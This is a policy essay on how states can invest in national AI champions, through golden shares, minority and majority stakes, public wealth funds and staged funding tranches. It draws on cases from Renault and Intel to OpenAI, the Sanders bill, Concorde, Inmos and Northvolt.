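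The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake but got no vote that would let it stop the company from closing a factory, whereas at US Steel it got that power for nothing, through a golden share. But a golden share can be expensive for a company's owners. If a plant loses $50 million a year and a veto keeps it open for three years, they lose $150 million. Nippon accepted this risk because it badly wanted to buy US Steel. Investors in an AI start-up could back a different one instead, or ask for a much lower price.

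Narrow vetoes do less damage. The British state holds a single £1 "golden share" in the weapons maker BAE Systems to keep the company under British control. No foreign shareholder may own more than 15 per cent, and the chief executive must be British. BAE has had such rules since the 1980s and still raises money from investors around the world. A golden share in an AI champion could similarly let the state veto a foreign takeover, the transfer of model weights abroad and the withdrawal of service from hospitals or the army. It should not cover redundancies or the choice of research projects, because a minister would then face pressure to intervene whenever the company made an unpopular decision.

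R Street uses "golden share" for almost any small public stake that gives politicians influence. This blurs the difference between a veto written into a company's rules and an ordinary shareholding combined with informal pressure, which a government can apply without owning a stake.

### How France overruled Renault's board

An ordinary minority stake can also give a state more power than its size suggests. In 2015 France owned 15 per cent of the carmaker Renault. A law passed the year before gave two votes per share to investors who had held their shares for at least two years, unless shareholders rejected the system by a two-thirds vote. Renault's board asked them to reject it and keep one vote per share.

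According to R Street, the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, then spent about $1.3 billion raising the state's holding to almost 20 per cent shortly before the meeting. Many shareholders never vote, which makes a large block more powerful. If the owners of 65 per cent of a company's shares vote, someone with 20 per cent of the shares casts 31 per cent of the votes and needs very few allies to reach the one-third that blocks a two-thirds majority. At Renault, the board lost because only about 60 per cent of the votes supported it, short of the two-thirds it needed.

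Double votes then made the state's original stake more powerful. If only the state had qualified, its 15 shares in every 100 would have carried 30 votes out of 115, or 26 per cent. Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, objected to this influence, and in December 2015 the state agreed to cap its votes on most matters at just under 18 per cent. It sold the extra shares in 2017.

R Street calls this political control over a commercial decision. France had a case, since double votes reward patient investors, but it was also using its own law to strengthen its position as a shareholder. An AI company that accepts a passive state investor should therefore ask for a limit on how many more shares the state may buy and a rule that fixes the state's votes even if company law changes.

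### Majority and full ownership

A state with most of the votes can replace the board and decide what the company builds. It receives most of the profits and, unlike the holder of a golden share, can make the company do something new. Majority ownership makes sense if a government needs work that it cannot specify well enough in a contract, or if the private owners have run out of money. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, the US government took about 60 per cent of General Motors and 92 per cent of the insurer AIG. It had sold its shares in both by the end of 2013.

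Private investors will pay less for shares in a majority state-owned champion because they risk losing money whenever ministers put a public aim ahead of profit. Its managers have to please ministers as well as customers. Its rivals have to compete with a company that nearly everyone expects the state to rescue (the soft budget constraint).

Full state ownership removes the conflict with private shareholders. It could suit a laboratory that builds secret models for the intelligence services and sells nothing. But it creates a serious recruitment problem for a commercial champion, because leading AI developers give researchers much of their pay in shares. A state-owned laboratory would have to offer more cash or give staff a claim on future profits. It would also have to fund every new training run without selling shares to private investors, since that would end full state ownership.

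### OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds company shares for citizens' benefit. It wanted every citizen, including those with no investments, to have a stake in the growth from AI. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* cites reports that OpenAI could donate some of its shares to start the fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Deutscher's summary of that report describes the talks as at an early stage and adds that the government might also seek 5 per cent of other developers.

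Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 per cent state holding would be worth $42.6 billion. The state's percentage would shrink as OpenAI issued more shares. If the number of shares grew by a fifth, the state would own 5 of every 120 shares, or about 4.2 per cent. If new investors paid full price, the company's value would also rise by a fifth, and the state's holding would still be worth $42.6 billion. If the company gave the new shares away and gained nothing from doing so, the holding would fall to $35.5 billion. A government that also wanted to preserve its voting power would need the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage.

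$42.6 billion divided among all Americans is about $125 each. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, calculated a more generous version, in which the state would take 5 per cent of the 12 largest American AI companies and share it among citizens under 18. Each would get a one-off sum of just under $20,000. Mallaby doubts that this would make up for a career that AI had badly damaged.

Mallaby suspects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly wants investors to believe that the government will help find customers. Hillman calls the offer closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Nobody outside the company can be sure of its motives, but the usual reason for state investment does not apply, because OpenAI had just announced $122 billion in new commitments from investors and the United States has several other leading laboratories.

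### The Trump administration's position

President Trump said in June 2026 that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes under discussion as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August, reported that the White House had released no details as of July. At that point, a stake in OpenAI was reportedly under negotiation, and no contract had been published.

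The legal route is also unclear. According to the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, the administration made its earlier investments under the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, or by turning government loans into shares. None of these obviously covers a gift from a company that doesn't need help. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism existed, and Deutscher notes that Congress might have to pass a law. A lawsuit already challenges the government's stake in Intel on the grounds that it needed Congress's permission. A bill in the House of Representatives would create a legal framework for such investments.

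By the summer of 2026, Hillman's team had counted about 30 American deals involving shares or warrants, worth $26.7 billion. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) describes the stakes in Intel, MP Materials and two other mining companies as a consistent strategy. Patterson and Mallaby see much less order, since several departments make deals and no single official is responsible for the whole portfolio. Hillman offers something more useful than either description, a test of whether an industry is strategically important and whether private investors are unwilling to fund it. Rare-earth mining meets both conditions. OpenAI is strategically important, but private investors are willing to fund it.

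### Sanders's plan for 50 per cent

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own a large part of those companies. He also wants the public to be able to block decisions that would harm it, which a passive stake would not allow. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the proposed fund's initial value at $7 trillion.

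The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to separate their AI operations. Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains, so an investor's 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes.

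A commission of seven people would vote these shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. The directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The bill's safeguards include public voting records, bans on bailouts and on owning AI shares while serving, and a limit of four commissioners from any one party. But the president would choose all seven from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party controlled the White House and both chambers, its leaders would control the whole selection process.

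The bill would also make it harder for companies to raise money, because whenever they later issued shares, they would have to give the Treasury the same number for free. Suppose a company is worth 100, with the Treasury and private owners each holding 50, and it needs 20 from a new investor. If the investment raises the company's value by 20, to 120, the Treasury's half is worth 60, the new investor needs shares worth 20, and the original private owners are left with 40. They would avoid a loss only if the investment added at least 40 to the company's value. The company would therefore turn down any project worth less than twice its cost, unless it could pay for it by borrowing or from its own income. This would be a heavy burden on developers that need outside investors to fund their next training run.

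The promised payments look uncertain too. Sanders's office expects to distribute 5 per cent of the fund each year, or more than $1,000 a person. Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends, not from selling shares, and admitted that many AI companies were not yet profitable. On a fund of $7 trillion, 5 per cent is $350 billion, and because the public would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to all shareholders.

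Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action, and Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. If it does pass, the Congressional Research Service notes, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

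### State stakes in China and India

China set up its National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). In mid-2026 the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in The Wire China that the fund was reportedly finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first round of outside investment. Zhang thinks the fund is aiming for more than a single champion. DeepSeek had reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips, and state investment could encourage more such work. Better models for Huawei's chips would give other developers a reason to buy the chips.

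On that view, the state's return would come partly from the chip industry, so DeepSeek's own profits would be a poor measure of success. The state might also push DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's would produce a better model. Chinese officials have obtained control cheaply before. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint a director. China's state investments often carry decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service.

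India reportedly plans to take its stake in Sarvam AI in return for public compute, which raises the question of how to price the compute. If a start-up is worth £190 million before the deal and receives compute that would cost £10 million to rent, a fair stake would be £10 million out of £200 million, or 5 per cent. But rental prices can fall quickly. If they halve before the start-up uses most of the compute, it will have given away too many shares. The state could avoid this by taking shares in stages as it provides the compute, using that day's rental price.

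### Does owning one company bias the state against its rivals?

Critics of state ownership argue that a government with shares in one developer will favour it. Zhang similarly suggests that the state may hesitate to act against a laboratory it partly owns, whether over safety or competition. The strength of the financial motive depends on the size of the stake.

Suppose a rival bids 100 for a ministry contract and the champion submits an equally good bid of 110, on which it would make a profit of 20. If the state owned 5 per cent of the champion, its share of that profit would be 1, far less than the extra 10 it would pay, so it should still choose the rival. At 50 per cent, its share would be 10, and it would have no financial reason to prefer either bid. If its stake were larger still, the champion would look like the better deal despite its higher price.

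When a state regulates a company in which it holds a small stake, concern for reputation is probably a stronger source of bias than money. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a state with a 5 per cent stake about $4.3 billion. That is small next to the federal budget and could be far less than the cost of an accident, but the minister who announced the investment might find the loss embarrassing.

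The best evidence of favouritism so far comes from Intel. Patterson and Mallaby cite a New York Times report that Lutnick phoned technology leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook and Elon Musk, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. The government had agreed to vote with Intel's board, so the episode shows that a passive shareholder can still favour its company. But Washington had wanted to strengthen Intel for years before it bought shares, so Lutnick might have made the same calls anyway.

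### Equal stakes and independent funds

One remedy is for the state to own the same percentage of every leading developer. It would then have little financial reason to help OpenAI against Anthropic, since it would lose on one holding roughly what it gained on the other. Newcomers would be worse off, because every customer they won would come from a company in which the state had shares.

Equal stakes can also give the state a reason to dislike competition altogether. Suppose two developers would earn 100 each if they avoided a price war and 40 each if they fought one. If the state owned 5 per cent of both, a price war would cut its income from 10 to 4. If it owned half of both, its income would fall from 100 to 40. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but an official responsible for increasing the value of the shares might privately prefer that the developers avoid a price war.

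The American Action Forum raises a related objection to the Sanders bill. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and the Forum worries that public directors with identical goals would lead rivals to act alike. Its suggestion that common ownership is itself generally illegal goes too far, since index funds own shares in many competitors. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but that ban would be hard to enforce if every public director were instructed to promote the same goals. Equal stakes in competitors are safer if they are small and carry no votes.

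Another remedy is to give the shares to an independent fund that ministers cannot instruct. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so the Norwegian government has little power to help the companies the fund owns. Singapore's state investor, Temasek, has professional managers and publishes audited reports, but it owns about half of Singapore Airlines. When the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, Temasek backed a rescue of the airline worth up to S$15 billion. Any owner might have done the same, but the case shows that a large domestic champion can be hard to abandon even when an independent fund holds the shares.

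Diversification helps more than independence alone. If a fund has 1 per cent of its assets in the champion, the champion's collapse will barely affect it. A fund that started with only donated OpenAI shares would depend on OpenAI until it had sold most of them. Iqbal argues that direct state ownership of a company's shares creates a conflict whenever the state must regulate the company, but that a company's contribution to a diversified citizens' fund does not. To diversify, the fund could take cash from OpenAI instead of shares, or sell the shares gradually under a published timetable.

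Public wealth funds also need a source of money. Norway and Alaska used oil income. Alaska created its fund in 1976, began paying dividends six years later and paid $1,000 a person in 2025. Canada launched its own fund in April 2026 with C$25 billion from the federal government, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026). A government that already runs a deficit has to borrow to buy shares. If it borrows at 4 per cent and the shares return 3 per cent, citizens end up poorer, even if the fund looks large.

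### Combining money and control

A government can use separate instruments for investment and control. For an early-stage champion that needs capital, it could buy preferred shares with few votes and put them in an independent fund that also invests in other companies. A separate department could hold a golden share with vetoes over a foreign takeover, the export of model weights and the loss of essential services. The fund would have no power over those decisions, so they would be made by a department that gains nothing from a higher share price.

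A golden share would suit a country worried about dependence better than a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would suit the United States, which already has legal authority over the company. It also costs far less than majority ownership. But it only lets the government block a company's decisions. If the champion does not want to build what the government needs, the government will have to pay for it through a contract or buy enough shares to choose the board.

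Political interference would probably appear in small requests before it appeared in a formal vote. Ministers might ask the fund to buy more of the champion after a bad year, or officials might phone the champion's potential customers. The department might try to stop redundancies by threatening to use its veto over foreign takeovers. A public record of each request, veto and extra share purchase would make this interference easier to notice. If investors start demanding a discount to invest in the champion, the state's vetoes are probably too broad or too unpredictable.

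## Funding the champion in stages and planning its end

A government can fund a champion by buying shares in it, giving it money or computing time, lending to it, guaranteeing its debts or promising to buy what it makes. These options differ mainly in who bears the loss if the project fails. The table covers a hypothetical project that needs £100 million and leaves nothing of value if it fails.

| Way of paying | State's loss if the project fails | State's return if it succeeds |
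|---|---|---|
| Grant of £100m | £100m | Nothing beyond the usual taxes |
| Compute credits worth £100m | Computing time that others could have used | Nothing, unless the contract adds a right to buy shares |
| £100m of shares | £100m | Part of any dividends and sale price |
| Guarantee for 80 per cent of a £100m loan | £80m | A fee, if the state charges one |
| Launch loan of £100m | £100m, less any repayments | Repayment out of sales, often with interest |
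| Promise to buy £100m of the product | Nothing | The product, at the agreed price |

Grants are quick to arrange and suit work that other developers can use, such as a public dataset. When a grant pays for a company's own product, taxpayers carry the risk while shareholders keep the profit. Compute credits, which are free hours on state-owned computers, are a little safer because the state keeps the computers if the champion fails.

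With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay a lender if the company can't. Ministers can easily treat the guarantee as free because it costs nothing at first. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar-panel maker Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost nearly all of the money. The department also lent Tesla $465 million in 2010. Tesla repaid the loan early, in 2013, which ended the government's right to buy Tesla shares cheaply, so taxpayers earned little more than interest.

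European governments have used launch loans to help Airbus develop new aircraft. Airbus repays each loan through a levy on the aircraft it delivers, so a government gets its money back only if airlines buy enough of them. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited these loans to a third of development costs, so Airbus still had much of its own money at risk. The loans for the A380 went badly even so, because Airbus delivered only 251 of the aircraft. When it announced in 2019 that production would end, it had repaid about a third of a German loan of more than €900 million. The World Trade Organization also ruled that Airbus had received better terms than private lenders would have offered, and in 2019 it let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

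An AI champion would need a different repayment rule from an aircraft maker, because an aircraft stays on sale for decades and an AI model is sold for only months. A levy on one named model might raise almost nothing. A 5 per cent levy on all revenue would raise £100 million a year from a champion with annual sales of £2 billion.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided that it meets a published standard. In its hardware plan of June 2026, the UK government promised £150 million, up from an original £100 million, for new kinds of inference chips, which run AI models after training. It also planned to spend another £250 million on specialised chips for the same £750 million public supercomputer. If no new chip meets the standard, the government pays nothing under the commitment. But a company gets no money from the commitment while it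 is developing the chip, so this method works best for one that already has investors or can find a lender willing to accept the promise as security.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help attract money for AI data centres, whose useful life is hard to predict. OpenAI's expansion plans would cost more than $1 trillion, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported her saying that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more on top of their owners' money. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop.

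Friar was right about the effect on borrowing, but the financing is cheaper because taxpayers take on much of the risk. Suppose a data centre costs 100. Without a guarantee, lenders provide 60 at 9 per cent interest and the owners put in 40. With a guarantee, lenders provide 80 at 5 per cent and the owners put in 20. The yearly interest falls from 5.4 to 4, even though the debt is larger. If the project fails and the building and its ageing chips sell for 50, the owners lose 40 and the lenders 10 without the guarantee. With it, the owners lose 20, the lenders lose nothing and taxpayers lose 30.

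Friar withdrew the idea within hours, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) quotes him and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who promised "no federal bailout for AI". Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites other officials who said the idea was not under consideration.

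OpenAI had asked for public support before. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a March 2025 letter in which the company recommended tax credits and loans for builders of AI infrastructure, and an October letter in which it asked the government to extend a chipmaking tax credit to more of the AI supply chain. Friar's remark therefore looks like more than a slip of the tongue, although a tax credit doesn't make taxpayers responsible for a company's debts.

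Sacks also justified refusing a bailout by saying that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and that others would replace any that failed. This makes the refusal fairly believable. A country with one champion could not make that argument, and the champion's lenders would know it.

Refusing a guarantee in advance is also easier than refusing a rescue later. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted in November 2025 raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until a rescue became unavoidable. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this, but it could happen unintentionally. By July 2026 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a gift of shares to the government, which would find it harder to let the company fail if it owned part of it.

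### Paying in four tranches

Under most of these methods, a government can limit its losses by paying in tranches, which are instalments released only when the champion has met stated conditions. Suppose a competitive frontier model would cost £10 billion to build. The government divides the money into four tranches and sets a test, or gate, before each of the last three. It estimates that the champion has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of the first two gates and a 70 per cent chance of passing the third.

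| Tranche | Condition for payment | Chance that the government pays it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1bn | The champion signs the contract | 100% | £1.00bn |
| £2bn | A small model matches the best open model of its size | 60% | £1.20bn |
| £3bn | A larger model is at most nine months behind the frontier and has paying customers | 36% | £1.08bn |
| £4bn | The next model is at most six months behind, and most revenue comes from customers who could have chosen a rival | 25.2% | £1.01bn |
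| Total: £10bn | | | £4.29bn |

Funding the champion in stages would cost the government about £4.3 billion on average, against £10 billion if it commits everything at once. The government would stop after spending £1 billion in four cases out of ten, and would spend the full £10 billion in about one case out of four.

The saving affects which projects are worth trying. Suppose a project succeeds if its model passes every gate and is worth nothing otherwise. The government then has a 25.2 per cent chance of success however it pays. With payment in tranches, the project is worthwhile if success would bring the country more than £17 billion. That threshold rises to almost £40 billion if the government has to commit £10 billion at the start.

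Paying the same tranches in reverse order, with £4 billion first and £1 billion last, would raise expected spending to £6.8 billion, so the champion should do the cheapest informative experiments first. Spending on chips is harder to delay than spending on salaries, because a developer may have to order chips and grid connections a year or more before it needs them. The champion could rent computing power for the early stages, or the state could own the data centre and offer it to other developers if the champion fails.

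The conditions for each stage of funding should measure how far the champion's models are behind the frontier instead of setting a fixed score. South Korea's contest uses a moving target of this kind. The conditions should also cover sales, because a laboratory can build an excellent model that nobody wants to pay for, and contracts with ministries can hide the lack of demand.

Private co-investment provides another check. The government could require outside investors to put in £1 for every £4 of public money at each gate. They would have to buy the same class of shares as the state and bear the same losses, because an investor with a state guarantee has little reason to examine the project carefully.

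An assessor from outside the champion and its sponsoring ministry should decide whether the champion has passed. The assessor could run secret tests on the finished model, inspect the sales contracts and publish the result on the day ministers receive it. The assessor should receive the same fee whether the champion passes or fails, and should own no shares in the company or its rivals.

NASA tried something close to this in 2006, when it wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler and promised each fixed payments for reaching technical and financial milestones. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and gave a new award to Orbital Sciences. SpaceX and Orbital both later delivered cargo. NASA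 could be strict because it had a second company under contract and others willing to replace the one that failed.

### Will the government really stop?

Britain and France found it much harder to stop the supersonic airliner Concorde. Their 1962 treaty to build it had no clause that let either country leave. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue. The estimated cost rose from about £160 million to more than £1 billion, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

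Staging saves much less if ministers pay the next tranche to a champion that has just failed a gate. Suppose they do so half the time, and the champion then has the usual chance of passing the next gate. The chances of payment at the three gates rise from 60, 60 and 70 per cent to 80, 80 and 85 per cent. Expected spending rises from £4.3 billion to £6.7 billion, so the government loses more than two-fifths of the saving.

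A written stopping rule should therefore end funding by default. The next tranche would lapse unless the assessor certified that the champion had met the conditions. The champion could have one extension of up to six months, with only enough money to keep its staff. A future parliament could still approve a rescue, but ministers would have to publish their reasons and ask for the money in a separate vote.

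The rule is also easier to keep if the government can recover something by stopping. In the earlier example of the soft budget constraint, finishing a poor project left the government 30 better off than stopping it. If the government owned the chips and could rent them to other developers for 40, stopping would leave it 10 better off than finishing. A plan for reusing the champion's chips, data and staff makes a threat to stop more believable, and the government needs that plan before the champion gets into trouble.

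Strict gates can also end good projects. If an assessor wrongly fails a promising champion one time in ten, a champion that faces three gates has a 27 per cent chance of wrongly losing its funding. A short extension helps because the assessor can look again. More gates would catch bad projects sooner, but they would also take up researchers' time and create more chances for error, so three or four are probably enough.

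Private partners can accept funding that depends on results, but they worry that ministers might cancel a successful project after an election or a budget crisis. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this at each of three gates, the project has about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding cancellation. For an investor whose shares pay off only if every tranche arrives, shares that would otherwise be worth £1 billion are worth about £510 million. The state then has to give up more of the company or pay more of the bill itself.

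To reassure investors, the government could place the whole £10 billion in an escrow account controlled by an independent trustee. The trustee would pay the champion when the assessor certified a pass and return the remaining money if the champion failed. The same arrangement could improve Leicht's $500 billion coalition plan. Members still could not withdraw their contributions early, but they would not have to keep paying for a project that wasn't working.

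Some warning signs would appear before an open rescue. Officials might rewrite a condition shortly before the test, replace an assessor whose last report was critical, or grant extensions routinely. Ministers might start to praise the champion for the number of people it employs, even though it was supposed to produce a model.

### Evidence on public and private venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares, usually over several rounds. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies that had government-sponsored investors, private investors or both. Companies with both raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-sponsored ones. They were also more likely to exit successfully, through a stock-market flotation or a sale.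 Markets with more government venture money had more funded companies and more funding per company, so the public money seems mostly to have added to private money instead of replacing it.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Brander, Du and Hellmann found that companies did worse when government-sponsored investors provided a large share of their funding, mostly when the investments were made while private venture capital was plentiful. Results were better only with funds that governments supported but did not fully own. A statistical check suggested that investors' skill at picking promising companies did not explain the results.

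Findings from Canada are less encouraging. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) found suggestive evidence that public money had pushed out private money and that government-backed investors had helped companies less effectively.

Newer work mostly supports mixing government and private investment. In 2017 Douglas Cumming, Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu found that European companies with both independent private and government investors were more likely to reach a good exit than companies with private investors alone. Companies with only government investors did worse than those with only private ones. Such comparisons can't show that mixing caused the better exits, because private investors may join the government only in companies that were already doing well.

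Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of American energy research grants addresses that doubt better by comparing companies that officials had ranked just above the cut-off for a grant with companies just below it, which should have been similar. A first grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. Second grants of about $1 million did little to increase that chance. These results support small early payments that let a company prove something to private investors, but they are much less informative about a £4 billion tranche for a training run.

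### Britain's Sovereign AI Fund as a portfolio

Britain limits its risk by backing many companies with fairly small sums. The UK Sovereign AI Fund invests between £1 million and £10 million at a time and offers companies awards and contracts of up to £10 million. It buys shares alongside private investors on market terms, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). The UK government put the wider budget for helping start-ups with research at £282 million.

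By November 2026 the fund's holdings ranged from chips to medicine. After Callosum, its first investment, it bought shares in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, according to *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British founded AI company*. It joined the British Business Bank in backing Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, wants to build AI that learns for itself instead of copying human data, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. In August, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced a stake in OLIX, a chip designer. The fund then invested in Agon and Fractile.

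Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* explains that such a fund relies on a few very successful companies to make up for the losses on the others. Suppose the fund put £10 million into each of 50 companies. If 35 failed completely, 10 returned the original money, four returned five times as much and one returned 30 times as much, the fund would get back £600 million on its £500 million. Half of that would come from one company, and without that return the fund would lose £200 million. A high failure rate is therefore normal, and selling the best company too early could turn a profit into a loss.

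This also makes it easier to stop funding than it would be with a single champion, because the fund can decline to reinvest in a weak company without abandoning the national plan. But £10 million won't get any company to the frontier. If one needs £1 billion, the state must find most of the money elsewhere or accept a shrinking stake.

The evidence on venture capital partly supports the fund. The fund invests with private partners and usually provides a small part of the money, an approach associated with better results. But the state owns the fund outright, and private money for British AI is plentiful. Venture funding doubled to $7.9 billion in a year, according to the fund's strategy. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had other ways to raise money. The fund would probably add more to the budget of a start-up that private investors liked but could not fully finance.

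Computing time may be the Sovereign AI fund's more valuable offer. In its first three months, the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, could provide about 48 million chip-hours a year if it did nothing else. The fund announced in June that it would double the amount available, but applicants may have asked for more than they needed because the time was free. A small charge, payable in shares, would show how much they really wanted it.

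The October 2026 budget changed the fund's scope more than its method. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported £60 million for the procurement scheme and £18 million for a chip design academy, in addition to HM Treasury's £60 million for investments. The three sums total £138 million, which may explain the Cabinet Office's figure of £140 million. The fund will also start to invest in physical and industrial AI, such as robots and advanced manufacturing.

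In *24 Months*, an essay from her time as technology secretary, Kendall accepted that some of the fund's bets would fail and promised to keep backing the team when they did. That is the right attitude to a portfolio, as long as ministers judge the fund on its results after several years. It would be wrong for a single champion, whose managers would conclude that failure had no consequences.

### Selling the champion or its shares

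A government can end its involvement by selling the whole company to another business, selling shares on a stock market, merging it with another developer or closing it. Selling shares slowly after a flotation usually gives the public a clear price and lets the company stay independent. A merger with a domestic rival may save a struggling laboratory, but it removes a competitor.

Britain's National Enterprise Board, which the Labour government set up in 1975, shows that state investment can end differently from how it was planned. Its supporters wanted it to buy stakes in successful manufacturers, but by 1979 it had spent 85 per cent of its budget on Rolls-Royce and British Leyland, both of which had already needed rescuing. It also held about a quarter of ICL, the computer maker. The new Conservative government sold that stake in December 1979 for about £37 million. Fifteen months later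 it guaranteed £200 million of ICL's loans because ministers still felt responsible for the country's main computer company.

The board's most ambitious investment was Inmos, a chipmaker it founded in 1978 with a promise of £50 million in two equal tranches. The second tranche was late because the Conservatives were unsure about the project after they took office. They released it in 1980 on condition that Inmos build its factory in south Wales instead of Bristol, where it had its headquarters. This was a bad condition for a tranche, because it helped an area that needed jobs but gave ministers no evidence of whether the chips would work. Inmos did make successful memory chips and an inventive processor called the transputer. In 1984 the state sold 76 per cent of the company to Thorn EMI, a British electronics group, for £95 million. That was well above the original £50 million, but the state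 had provided further support by then.

Inmos appears to have helped the chip industry around Bristol, where one of its former engineers co-founded the AI chipmaker Graphcore. The case that it helped create Arm, now Britain's most valuable technology company, is weaker. Kendall credits Inmos because some of its former employees joined Arm, but Arm's first chips came from engineers at Acorn, a computer company in Cambridge. A failed or sold champion can leave a country with useful skills, but only if other employers are there to hire its former staff.

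Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the Franco-Italian chipmaker SGS-Thomson in 1989, so the earlier choice of a British buyer had kept the company in British hands for only five years. A government that wants a company to stay in domestic hands needs conditions that also bind later owners.

### Protecting publicly funded work from a foreign takeover

In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish AI company with about 300 employees, for $665 million. Silo had trained language models for Finnish and other European languages on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. Providing the computing time had not made Finland or the European Union shareholders, so they received none of the sale price. Europeans could keep using the models because Silo had published their weights. Silo's researchers also kept working in Helsinki, but Finland lost control over what they would build next.

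In *Who owns the future?*, Darling argues that Britain faces the same risk. Darling's campaign group, The New Contract, used freedom of information requests to look at the companies the Sovereign AI Fund had supported. More than a third were American-owned, and the government had attached no conditions that would stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a technology giant. The state still has some power to intervene, though Darling says the lack of conditions leaves it helpless. Under a British law in force since 2022, anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in a sensitive part of the AI industry must notify the government, which can block the purchase on national security grounds. The government can't use the law to block a sale that merely moves profits and jobs abroad, or to stop engineers from leaving.

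A government could add its own conditions, but these can reduce a company's value. Suppose a foreign company would pay £600 million for a start-up and the best domestic buyer would pay £400 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance of such a foreign bid, a ban on foreign buyers lowers the start-up's expected value by £40 million. Founders would want compensation for that loss if they accepted public money, and the best ones might look for funding elsewhere.

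Other conditions protect the public at a lower cost. The state could keep a permanent licence to run and modify any model it had paid for, and store a copy of the weights on its own secure computers. A foreign buyer could still use the model everywhere else, so the price would fall much less than under a ban. The contract could also require the company to repay its grants with interest if it moved its research abroad within ten years. If hospitals or the army depend on the champion, a golden share with a veto over foreign takeovers is probably worth the extra cost.

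### Closing a champion

Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, was Europe's main hope of competing with Chinese suppliers. It raised about $15 billion in shares, loans and public support, and carmakers placed large orders. It then started work on factories in Germany and Canada before its first factory, in northern Sweden, could produce reliably. In 2023 the Swedish factory produced less than 1 per cent of its intended capacity. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

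Making further funding depend on delivered batteries would have exposed the problem before the expansion. Customers could cancel their orders, so the orders were weaker evidence of demand than they seemed. An AI champion could similarly mislead its funders by reporting the value of its contracts instead of how much customers were using its models.

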